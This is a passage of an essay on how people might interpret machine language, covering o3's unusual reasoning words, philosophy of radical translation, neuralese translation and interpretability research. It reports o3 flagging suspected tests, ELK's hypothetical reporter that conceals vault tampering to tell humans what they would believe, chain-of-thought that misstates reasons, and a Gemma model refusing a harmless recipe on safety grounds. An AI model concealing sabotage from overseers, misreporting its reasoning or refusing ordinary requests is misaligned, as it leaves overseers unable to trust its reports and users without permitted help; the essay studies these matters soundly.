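1a3orn argued that much apparent novelty is imitation of human shorthand. In long problems about animals, DeepSeek's V3.2 began to drop verbs and shorten names, but this didn't save space, as a new code designed for brevity would. "Fish" is one token and "Fs" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full words. Some models also insert Chinese phrases into English reasoning, occasionally with a wrong character that sounds like the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound. A model has no keyboard, so it presumably learned the error from people's hurried notes. This is good evidence that the text was human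 in origin, but it applies less to o3, whose strings do not resemble anybody's notes.

Schoen replied that familiar words drift until an outsider can't follow them, as they do in notes that a person writes only for herself. Nobody, he said, was claiming that a language had sprung up from nothing. He had seen transcripts from o3 before its safety training, the later phase that teaches a model how to behave. The long repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions" were far rarer in them, but other peculiar terms were already common. If that is right, the most bizarre strings look like damage from safety training, so the subtler changes are a better guide to how rewarding right answers changes a model's vocabulary.

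Nostalgebraist still thought o3 looked like an exception, because models from Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others reason in fairly ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3. Schoen answered that their developers may have trained the reasoning text to be readable, in which case it doesn't show how models would write their reasoning without such training. Nostalgebraist objected that if every readable model might have been trained this way, no observation could count against Schoen's view. Both have a point. Outsiders rarely know what a company rewarded, so readable and unreadable models are both weak evidence. 1a3orn, who had suspected that the published examples were unusually odd, accepted that the strange words were very common in o3, but their frequency doesn't establish what they mean.

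The exchange also produced two words to which one could apply the test for a new sense, at least in part. One is "Redwood". Redwood Research is an organisation that studies AI safety, and o3 often wrote its name when it suspected that a question was part of a test. Perhaps "Redwood" had come to mean "a test of this kind", as people say "hoover" for any vacuum cleaner. Or o3 may have been using the name in its ordinary sense and guessing wrongly who had written the question, like Burge's patient with his false belief about arthritis. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, described similar remarks by OpenAI's GPT-5 as mistakes about who was running the test. To distinguish the two readings, one could tell o3 that a different organisation had written the question and see whether it still called the question "Redwood".

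The other word is "Myself", capitalized in the middle of a sentence. Schoen's impression was that o3 used it fairly consistently for the character that writes the reasoning, as distinct from ChatGPT, which gives the answer. Most of the uses that nostalgebraist had seen read just like "I" or "we". If nostalgebraist is right, replacing "Myself" with "I" throughout would not change o3's answers. If Schoen is right, that replacement should sometimes cause confusion between the two characters, and replacing "Myself" with "the one writing this reasoning" should avoid it. The word would then have a sense that o3's designers had not given it, and they could learn that sense from the phrase.

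## How could a programmer work out what a machine's words mean?

To test whether "Myself" has a new sense in o3's reasoning, someone must first suggest a paraphrase. Schoen could suggest one because o3 writes mostly in English, so familiar words surround the odd one. A programmer studying output D, or the messages of Kottur's agents, has no such familiar words to work from. Philosophers studied this problem decades ago, but with foreign speakers rather than machines.

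### The linguist and the rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist working without an interpreter among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "Gavagai". She writes down "rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she says "Gavagai?" on other occasions and finds that people agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when there isn't one.

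Quine pointed out that "gavagai" might still mean an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its parts and its present stage, and anyone who points at one points at the others. The linguist could point at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she must first translate the local expression for "is the same as". Someone who thinks "gavagai" means a rabbit part can translate that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", and the answers will fit both translations.

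Quine allowed the linguist to use only what speakers do and what happens around them as evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he concluded that no expression has a uniquely correct translation and that we should give up our traditional understanding of meaning. So he thought that once the linguist knew how people use "gavagai", there was nothing further to find out about its meaning.

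What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and a newcomer to their language knows neither. Donald Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the basis of meaning*, argued that the newcomer must therefore work out both at once, a task he called radical interpretation. The maker of the two meat-sorting machines faces the same difficulty. Suppose the nose sends *b* for spoiling meat but also for a fresh chop that smells of kitchen soap. *b* might mean "spoiling", in which case the nose is wrong about the chop, or it might mean "spoiling or soapy", in which case the nose is right.

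Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that, by her own standards, the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and fit together reasonably well, and then looks for meanings that make this so. Quine's similar maxim, quoted on Lander University's philosophy site, is that a translation is probably at fault if it makes someone say something startlingly false. The suggestion that "Redwood" has a new sense in o3's reasoning follows this maxim.

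Used crudely, charity would make every machine infallible, because an interpreter could always translate the nose's word as "spoiling or soapy" and count it as correct. Davidson avoided this by applying the principle to everything a speaker says, so an interpreter can accept an occasional mistake if the whole then makes better sense. A more serious problem is that the interpreter assumes the speaker broadly agrees with her. If a machine sorts meat by a difference no cook has noticed, a charitable cook will look for the nearest difference she knows and treat the mismatches as errors. Ressler has a similar worry, that interpreters project their own meaning. Davidson would have been less troubled, because he doubted that there could be a language nobody could translate.

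In *Radical interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) allowed the interpreter far more evidence. She starts with every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and wants to know what he believes, desires and means. Lewis summed up her problem as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." He admitted that nobody would face this task in real life, because nobody knows that much about a person.

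### What a programmer has that the linguist lacks

The task is much more realistic for machines. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a version of Lewis's problem that he calls computational interpretation. The interpreter of a neural network starts with its structure, weights, internal activity, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers thinks we can know almost completely what algorithm a machine runs and what it would do under different conditions.

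A programmer can also restore the machine to an earlier state and run it again as many times as she likes, with the same input or with one change. Quine's linguist cannot rewind a conversation to see what her informant would have said if the rabbit had been a hare. The programmer can also change an internal state directly and see what happens to the output.

This settles many questions that behaviour leaves open. If the nose sends *b* for a soapy chop, she can trace the signal back. She may find one detector for a substance that spoiling fat and soap both give off, which would make "spoiling, with an occasional false alarm" a more plausible meaning for *b*. Or she may find two detectors whose outputs meet just before *b*, which might mean that training had given soap a separate role.

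But it doesn't remove Quine's indeterminacy. Suppose a machine with a camera has an internal state G that is active when a rabbit is in view, and G feeds a counter. When two rabbits appear, the counter shows 2, not the number of ears and feet. This suggests that G is about rabbits, but a follower of Quine can reply that G is about rabbit parts and that the counter counts groups of parts that belong together. She reinterprets the counter to fit her reading of G, just as she reinterpreted "is the same as", and no measurement inside the machine can rule out her reading. Chalmers grants that theories that base a state's content on how a system uses it "often leave many indeterminacies". He would add information about what activates the state, but whatever activates G is both a rabbit and a collection of rabbit parts.

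This leftover indeterminacy should not worry a programmer much. "There's a rabbit" and "there's an attached rabbit part" are true in exactly the same situations, so she will expect the same things of the machine whichever translation she chooses. She should worry more about translations that match in every case she has checked but differ in others. "Wolf" and "snow" both fit all 100 training photographs, but only "snow" fits a photograph of a dog on snow, so a programmer who chose the wrong translation would be surprised by how the machine labelled it.

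The linguist also has an advantage over the programmer because she and her informants are human. People everywhere notice whole animals before they notice stages of animals, so "rabbit" is a good first guess. The agents that exchanged messages about photographs seem not to have been signalling about objects, although that was the natural guess. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis corrected himself for having asked about Karl in isolation. That would be right only if Karl were a unique being, but Karl is a member of a kind. For a new sort of machine, it isn't obvious what the kind is or whether the interpreter can learn anything from its other members.

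Access to the machine's insides is also not enough if content depends on things outside the machine. On Putnam's view, nobody could tell from a machine's weights whether its "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment when they are available. Otherwise she can use a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which usually explains the machine's behaviour just as well.

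### Matching a message to a word

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) at Berkeley turned the problem of interpreting a machine's messages into a calculation. They studied agents that communicate in lists of numbers. In one of their games, two cars must cross the same junction without colliding. Neither can see the other, so they exchange messages. The messages might give each car's exact position at every step, or only mark when it enters and leaves the junction, and nobody can tell which from the numbers alone.

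Ordinary machine translation learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing. Andreas and colleagues had no such pairs, because nobody speaks both English and the agents' code, but they did have recordings of people playing the same game in English. They proposed that an agent's message and an English word mean the same thing if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

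To calculate those beliefs, they used Bayes' rule. If a listener in situation *b* receives message *z*, the probability that the speaker is in situation *a* is

β(a) = p(z | a) · p(a, b) / Σ p(z | a′) · p(a′, b),

where the sum runs over all the situations *a*′ the speaker might be in. The first factor is how often speakers in situation *a* send *z*, which the researchers could estimate from the agents for a numerical message and from the recordings for an English word. They then measured how far the beliefs β from the message are from the beliefs β′ from the word, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

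D = Σ β(a) · ln(β(a) / β′(a)).

D is zero if the beliefs are identical and large if the word makes the listener dismiss a situation that the message made likely. Andreas and colleagues averaged D over the contexts in which speakers would use the message, and chose the word with the lowest average as the translation.

Suppose the hidden car can take only three actions, and the listener's own situation makes no difference. The table gives the probability she would assign to each action after hearing one of two words or receiving one of two messages.

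| | Turning left | Going straight | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "stop" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Message M | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Message N | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

For message M, the divergences are

from "left": 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.04,

from "stop": 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.46.

So M translates as "left", and the translation is good. For message N, the same calculation gives a distance of 0.41 for "left" and 0.42 for "stop". The procedure always outputs the closest phrase, so it translates N as "left" too. A programmer who saw only the two translations would think that M and N meant the same thing, but N means roughly "turning left or stopping". The phrase "not going straight" might have matched N almost perfectly, but the procedure can output only phrases that people said while playing. Andreas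 and colleagues suggested that future work might build new phrases. Meanwhile, a programmer should at least look at the distance as well as the word.

The distance D also limits how much reward a listener can lose by relying on a translation. Andreas and colleagues proved that, in a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2D) compared with one who shares the speaker's language. This limit is about 0.28 for M and about 0.91 for N, where it guarantees almost nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

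### True beliefs or useful actions?

A programmer might prefer to match messages by what listeners do when they receive them. Andreas and colleagues showed with an example that this can conflict with matching messages by what listeners believe. A speaker whose language has a name for every shape must tell a listener about a large hexagon, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The listener's language has only the words "few" and "many", for numbers of sides. The game has three shapes: a large one with few sides, the large hexagon, and a small one with many sides. If the message is translated as "many", the listener's belief is more accurate, but she may pull the wrong lever because one of the shapes with many sides is small. If it is translated as "few", she pulls the right lever because she falsely believes the shape has few sides.

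Andreas and colleagues chose to aim for accurate beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. This is the right choice for anyone asking what a machine means, because a translator rewarded only for successful cooperation might learn to mislead people whenever that helped.

The method worked well when agents described colours, and less well in the driving game. There, a listener had to say which of two situations a car had been in when it sent a message:

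| Speaker and listener | Correct |
|---|---|
| Two agents using their own code | 85% |
| Two speakers of English | 77% |
| Person to agent, translated | 61% |
| Agent to person, translated | 57% |
| Random translation | 50% |

The English-speaking listener in this test was a statistical model that agreed with real people 77 per cent of the time. A score of 57 per cent means that a translation tells the programmer something, but not much. The agents may have drawn distinctions that the players had no short phrase for, or the method may have translated ordinary meanings poorly. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though a list of messages with large distances would show where to look for such distinctions.

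The method's deeper limitation is that someone must list the situations the speaker's messages could be about before anyone can calculate a listener's beliefs. If the list for the meat robots left out freshness, a good signal would translate as noise.

### Translation when nobody has played the game

Andreas and colleagues needed people who had played the agents' game. Researchers who want to translate sperm whale communication have no equivalent, because no one has experience of living as a whale. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when translation could work from recordings alone.

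One approach assumes that a wrong translation will usually produce nonsense. A language model can help detect the nonsense, since it has learned which English texts are plausible. GPT-3, for example, assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The researcher considers many possible translators and picks the one whose output is most plausible overall.

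They illustrated this with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four English sentences about which sea creatures eat which. "Bwytaodd" matches "eat" because each occurs in every sentence of its language. "Siarc" matches "sharks" because each is the only word in its language that occurs twice in one sentence. "Eog" appears with "siarc", and "salmon" appears with "sharks", so "eog" matches "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". This matching gives roughly correct translations without a dictionary.

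Goldwasser and colleagues then proved a limit on the error for languages of this kind. Up to a constant factor, the share of wrongly translated sentences is at most

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m).

Here *n* is the number of things the English sentences describe, *r* is the number the unknown language describes, *d* is the average number of relations each thing has, α is how far the two languages agree about those relations, and *m* is the number of sentences collected. Collecting more sentences shrinks the part that contains *m* but leaves the rest unchanged. If herring and sardines had the same prey and predators, no number of sentences about what eats what would show which word meant which fish. Richer languages help, because doubling *d* halves the part that does not depend on *m*, but halving α quadruples it.

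The theorem assumes that the translators the researcher considers include a correct one, and that it never gives two different texts the same translation. Goldwasser and colleagues recognised that this may be unrealistic, and imagined a mermaid who speaks both English and whale. When whales discuss their sonar sense, for which English has few words, she might have to translate a whole conversation as "(something about echolocation)". If she does this for many different conversations, the assumption fails. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an extension to translators that lose information, but the programmer would still learn only the topic from such a translator. They tested the theory only on artificial languages, one of which had about ten things to talk about.

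### Turning agents' messages into captions

Machine codes are easier to test than whale calls, because a researcher knows what the sender was looking at. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained agents to pick one photograph out of ten using a message of six symbols. They then gave a translation system the messages and a large collection of English captions for photographs, without telling it which caption went with which message.

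They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many runs of words it shares with a reference text. Each photograph had five human captions, and they counted the best match. Among the trained agents, those whose target and distractors came from different categories produced the most translatable code, scoring 9.21. Those that had to distinguish similar things, such as a giraffe from a cow, scored lowest, at 6.08. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the translations of the trained agents' messages reflected something the agents had learned. The same system scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, though it had far fewer of them to learn from.

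A second measure used CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits a picture. The best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for captions written by people and 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages, which are meaningless. By this measure, the best translations were closer to those of the untrained agents' messages than to the human captions. Levy and colleagues found that the translations usually captured the main subject of a photograph but sometimes added things that weren't there, such as a mouse.

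Those inventions point to a problem like that of message N. The system learned English from captions, so it turns every message into something that reads like a caption. Levy and colleagues suspected that agents telling one giraffe from another relied on features such as the camera angle, the background and the animal's size. A message that meant "photographed from below" could come out as a fluent sentence about a giraffe by a tree. Levy and colleagues proposed a better test for future work, translating the English back into the agents' code and checking whether the receiver still finds the right photograph. If the translation had lost the camera angle, the receiver would often fail.

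The agents also had much in common with the people who wrote the captions. They saw the same photographs, and they shared a vision network already trained to recognise human categories. The researchers also chose the set-ups that gave the best results. Even so, agents trained from different random starting points developed different codes, and a message that translated well in one code might translate badly in another. A dictionary for one pair of agents would therefore be little use for another pair.

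### Translating one model's numbers into another's

Internal states may be more alike across models than invented codes are. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between models that turn a passage of text into a vector, called an embedding. They used a million passages for one model and a million different ones for the other. They trained a network to translate one model's vectors into vectors that a second network could not distinguish from the other model's own. The translating network also had to recover the original vector when it translated there and back, and to keep the vectors of similar passages similar. The method failed completely when the researchers dropped either of these last two requirements.

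To test the method, they translated an embedding and looked for the closest match among the target model's embeddings of 8,192 texts. On text like that used in training, this match was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some of these successes were easy, because for several pairs built on the same kind of network, the closest match was nearly always correct even without translation. For pairs built on different kinds of network, the untranslated embeddings were useless, but the method still found the right text at least 82 per cent of the time.

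Performance fell on unfamiliar material. With medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, and the best result between models built on different networks was 60 per cent. Translation to or from a model that had also learned from images was right between 0 and 72 per cent of the time. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times for each pair of models and kept the best run.

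The method works only if the models share structure. Jha and colleagues' Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge on a common way of representing things, even if their designs and training texts differ, and that a translator can learn this common structure without matching examples. Their results support the hypothesis for the text models they tested, but the poor matches with medical records and images suggest that the common structure is either incomplete or hard for the translator to find.

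If a programmer could translate a strange model's embeddings into those of a model she understands better, she could recover some of the content, as Jha and colleagues did when they extracted information about the text of emails from their translated embeddings. But the translator learns what the two models have in common. If the strange model has a concept that the familiar one lacks, the programmer may get the nearest familiar concept instead. The two models might also share a grouping that no person has ever noticed, and the translator could then translate it perfectly without helping her understand it.

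### What the machine represents and what people would believe

A programmer might prefer to train a translator on questions she can answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a problem this leads to. In its hypothetical example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place.

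If the system can predict that video accurately, it must somehow represent the tampering. The owner wants to ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, so she adds a component that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues call this component the reporter. The owner trains the reporter on simple situations in which people can see what happened and so know the right answer.

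Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor represents and works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video.

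| Situation | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Theft that people can see | yes | "No" | "No" |
| Theft hidden by tampering | no | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so they get the same score. If the people who write the training answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. The same difficulty arose for a chatbot trained on ratings, where "true" and "convincing to raters" fitted the training equally well. This indeterminacy matters in practice because the reporters disagree in exactly the situations for which the owner wanted a translation.

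Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected a method if they could conceive of a single way it might fail. Their argument doesn't show that training would produce the human simulator. They thought it plausible that an honest reporter would be the more natural result, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on, but they could not rule out the simulator.

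To find out which reporter she has, the owner could change the predictor's internal state and see whether the answers change. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a similar proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more or respond to changes in the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by using the state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state without describing it. To detect this, the owner would have to change the state that represents the tampering and check that the answer changes accordingly. But to find that state, she must already know what some of the predictor's states mean.

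Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose an easy question, since everyone understands what it is for a diamond to be on a pedestal. Even a perfect direct translator would answer using only concepts that people already have. If a cook asked it whether a piece of meat was rancid, it might truthfully answer "no" for meat that had just started to spoil, and the cook would learn nothing about the stage that D detects.

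### What a full reading would require

Even if a programmer discovers that D is about spoiling fat, she doesn't know what the robot is doing with that concept. It may be judging that the chop in front of it is spoiling, or working out what would happen if it were. A robot that makes cheese might be trying to bring spoiling about. Chalmers argues that we need to know a machine's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active is not enough, because they are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it.

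Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, in which a program would examine another system as it works and record what that system judges and wants, and how confident it is. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also record which earlier states were the reasons for later ones. To avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows the entries to describe "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has, since it represents one temperature and aims at another.

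Such a log would require a theory of which physical or computational facts give a state its content, and nobody has a complete one. Chalmers expects a good theory to combine what activates a state with what the state then does, and he thinks partial theories may be enough for particular systems. His survey of existing methods shows that they are far from producing a full log.

A common method is probing, in which researchers record a network's internal activity in situations they have already labelled and train a simple classifier to recover the labels. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) used probes to read the positions of the pieces from a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. When they altered the activity so that a probe would read a black piece as white, the network's moves better suited a board with a white piece there. This is good evidence that the network used this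 activity to represent the board. But to train a probe, researchers must already have the concept and know where it applies, so nobody could have trained one for the early stage of spoiling before someone had learned to recognise it.

Sparse autoencoders don't have this restriction. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity in terms of a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers don't decide beforehand what the units stand for. In 2024 Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Chalmers reports that just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and that Claude did the interpreting. Some of the others may be noise or may do something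 useful other than representing, but if the model has concepts that people lack, these units are one place to look for them.

Finding concepts is only part of the task, because a log must also record how they combine. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained probes for names and for countries, and another to detect which name went with which country, so that they could read off statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". But their method covers only the kinds of statement they designed it for, and neither it nor the autoencoder clearly shows whether the system believes a statement or wants it to be true. Chalmers also considers reading a model's chain of thought, which is already in sentences, but this text is often inaccurate about the reasons for an answer and leaves out a good deal.

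Lewis wanted each of Karl's beliefs expressed in a sentence of Karl's language or ours. Chalmers thinks a machine may have attitudes to propositions that neither language can express. A log would then need new notation, which might capture them only imperfectly. The maker of the smell network could write "D smell, confidence 0.8" and use the entry to predict that the robot will throw the meat away. She could refer to what the robot had detected but would still have to learn what a D smell is.

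## Can a machine explain its own words?

Unlike the smell network, a language model can answer questions. When a model writes "marinade" in the middle of a chemistry problem, someone could ask it what the word means. This takes almost no effort, and the person asking doesn't have to guess at a paraphrase or know which internal states matter. But the same weights produce both the model's use of the word and its answer about it, so whatever training did to the word could also affect the answer.

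A machine's explanation of its own words has no special authority. Most fluent English speakers use "the" correctly but would define it badly. A language model can also go wrong by drawing on the many explanations it has learned from people's writing. If someone asks what "marinade" means in its reasoning, it may repeat what people say about letting an idea marinate, even if it uses the word differently. Anthropic's researchers found this sort of mismatch when they traced how one of their models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

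### Teaching Gemma a new word

A model's explanation of a word is easier to check if we already know what the word does. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) made this possible by adding their own word to Gemma 3, a small language model from Google. The new word was a new embedding, which began as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single".

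They then chose a concept, such as flattery, and had a stronger model write three flattering answers to each of 700 questions. After every question they added "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the ~. Training adjusted only the new embedding, to make the flattering answers more probable and Gemma's usual answers less so. A prompt without the new word therefore got the same response as before. They gave Gemma no definition, so anything it could write about the word had to come from the new embedding and what it already knew.

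Hewitt and colleagues next asked Gemma about the word. Sometimes they asked for synonyms. For a fuller explanation they used 12 questions, such as what answers of this kind are like, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into a single instruction. To test the result they used what they call plug-in evaluation, which means taking the new word out of the prompt and putting the synonym or explanation in its place. If the explanation is good, Gemma should behave much as it did with the new word. The score is the share of the gap closed,

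(x − base) / (target − base),

where *base* is the average for Gemma's usual answers, *target* is the average for the training answers, and *x* is the average for the answers under test. For example, Gemma's usual answers had 42.9 sentences and the training answers for "single sentence" had 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a statement answer", the average was 7.0, so "statement" closed (7.0 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 86 per cent, of the gap.

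| Concept | New word | Long explanation | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

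On average, the long explanations worked almost as well as the words they explained. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the training with a different model, Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap and their word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2 per cent, although each word consisted of only 4,096 numbers.

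### Bad explanations and misleading scores

The word for answers full of "like" was the clearest failure of explanation. The word worked perfectly, but Gemma's synonyms for it, "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", had almost no effect. They probably came from the embedding's starting point, which was a copy of "single". The word for wrong answers also began as "single", and Gemma gave "small" and "tiny" as synonyms. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and Gemma offered "exact" and "precise". So Gemma seems to have been partly describing the word the researchers copied rather than what training turned it into. This doesn't always happen. Park and colleagues started from "general", but Mistral's synonyms for the child-friendly word included "childlike" and "simple".

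Even the 32 per cent for "like" may overstate how well Gemma can explain its own words. Its replies to the 12 questions were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspected that Gemini had picked up on this habit when it wrote the instruction. If so, the score partly reflects what Gemini inferred from Gemma's style rather than from its explanations. Gemini could have identified flattery in the same way, because gushing replies would reveal the concept however Gemma described it.

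An explanation can also score above 100 per cent and be wrong. The training answers for "wrong answer" were factually wrong, but the explanation was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to refuse to engage. A judging model rated the resulting answers as even more wrong than the training answers, hence the 127 per cent, but a person who relied on this explanation would have learned the wrong concept. A reasonable explanation can also fail the test. One of Gemma's synonyms for the long-answer word was "detailed", which most English speakers would find reasonable, yet requests for "a detailed answer" made Gemma's answers slightly shorter. Plug-in evaluation measures whether an explanation moves behaviour along one scale, which doesn't establish whether the explanation is true.

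Mistral also produced a few words that nobody had taught it. When Park and colleagues asked it to describe child-friendly answers, it wrote "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and explained the second as making things simple and easy to understand for everyone. They suspected that these were not invented vocabulary but failed attempts to write the new word, which the model had never had to generate in training. Its explanation of "Poornessily" is an ordinary description of the concept they had trained.

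### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word they had trained for single-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed "no", "lack" and "absence" among the synonyms. The etymology was invented. But when the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65 per cent of the way to a single sentence. They tried the same request on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not have the new word, and its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that causes the same behaviour in machines.

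"Lack" may mean "brief" to these models, or it may only make their answers shorter. The effect depends on the word, since "Give me a record answer" is just as odd and left Gemma's answers at 42.8 sentences. But a phrase can shorten an answer without meaning "brief", as "My train leaves in two minutes" does.

The ordinary sense of "lack" may be enough to explain the result. An answer that lacks things is sparse, and a person given the same request might also reply in a few words. Hewitt and colleagues used their own sense of English to judge the word unrelated to brevity, so it would be worth trying the request on people. If people also gave shorter answers, "lack" would not be a machine-only synonym. This explanation would also account for the effect on Gemini, since both models learned English, although both come from Google and may share other quirks.

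A new sense of a word should show up in more than one phrase. If "lack" meant "brief" to Gemma, Gemma should pick out the short answers from a mixed set when asked for the lack answers, and should take "a lack holiday" to mean a short one, such as a weekend away. "Lack" should also pass the test that o3's "vantage" has yet to pass. The results so far show that the word causes short answers, and I don't think they show more than that.

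### Whose concepts were they?

People chose all seven concepts in the table. To produce the training answers, the researchers gave a model English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". Each concept therefore went from English into examples, then into an embedding, then back into English. This is a good test of whether a model can report what it has learned, because the right answer is known, but it can't show that a model can explain a concept that people lack.

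Three members of the same team had set out to reach such concepts in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). They started from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to machines, and even those that look shared probably differ in detail. If researchers find a unit that tracks the sentiment of a text and label it "sentiment", they will tend to overlook how it differs from what people mean by sentiment. A new label would remind them that the concept they found is the machine's.

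In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues considered the objection that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. They granted that this might be so, but replied that long descriptions get in the way of thinking and talking. People who had no word for "house" could describe one each time, but they couldn't easily go on to form "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but if a description is always available, we can understand the machine with our existing vocabulary, though slowly, and that is most of what the title denies. To defend the title, they would need a machine concept that no description captures. They also rejected the suggestion that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve, because a machine that surpasses people must do things that people don't yet know how to do. That is plausible, though a superhuman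 skill could also consist of familiar concepts that the machine applies faster and more accurately.

The later results support the modest reading. English explanations closed 83 per cent of the gap and the new words closed 92 per cent, so existing vocabulary was nearly enough for these concepts. This is expected, because English instructions had defined them.

An experiment in the position paper came closer to a concept of the machine's own. The researchers had an earlier Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained a new word on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word stood for whatever Gemma rated as good. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers when the request was for something "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when it was for something "extremely not" good. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe,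 the model refused on safety grounds.

No person had decided what this word should pick out. But having the word only lets a user refer to Gemma's standard, and the position paper itself distinguishes referring to a concept from understanding it. The researchers learned about the standard by reading the answers, where they noticed that the good ones used effusive language and that refusals often scored lowest.

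If a word like this steers a model well and no explanation does as well in its place, the model may just be bad at explaining. The word for frequent use of "like" scored 103 per cent and the explanation scored 32, though anyone can state that concept in a sentence. A gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that the word expresses something English can't.

### Asking about internal states

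An explanation of a word may miss what is going on inside the model, so some researchers have tried to ask about the internal states directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a model to receive two things, a question in English and a recording of the original model's internal activity. They call the copy an activation oracle. They fed in each recorded vector *v* by adding it to the copy's own activity *h* at a placeholder in the prompt,

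h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|,

which keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the same size as *h*. The copy learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about instructions that the original model had received, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the recording.

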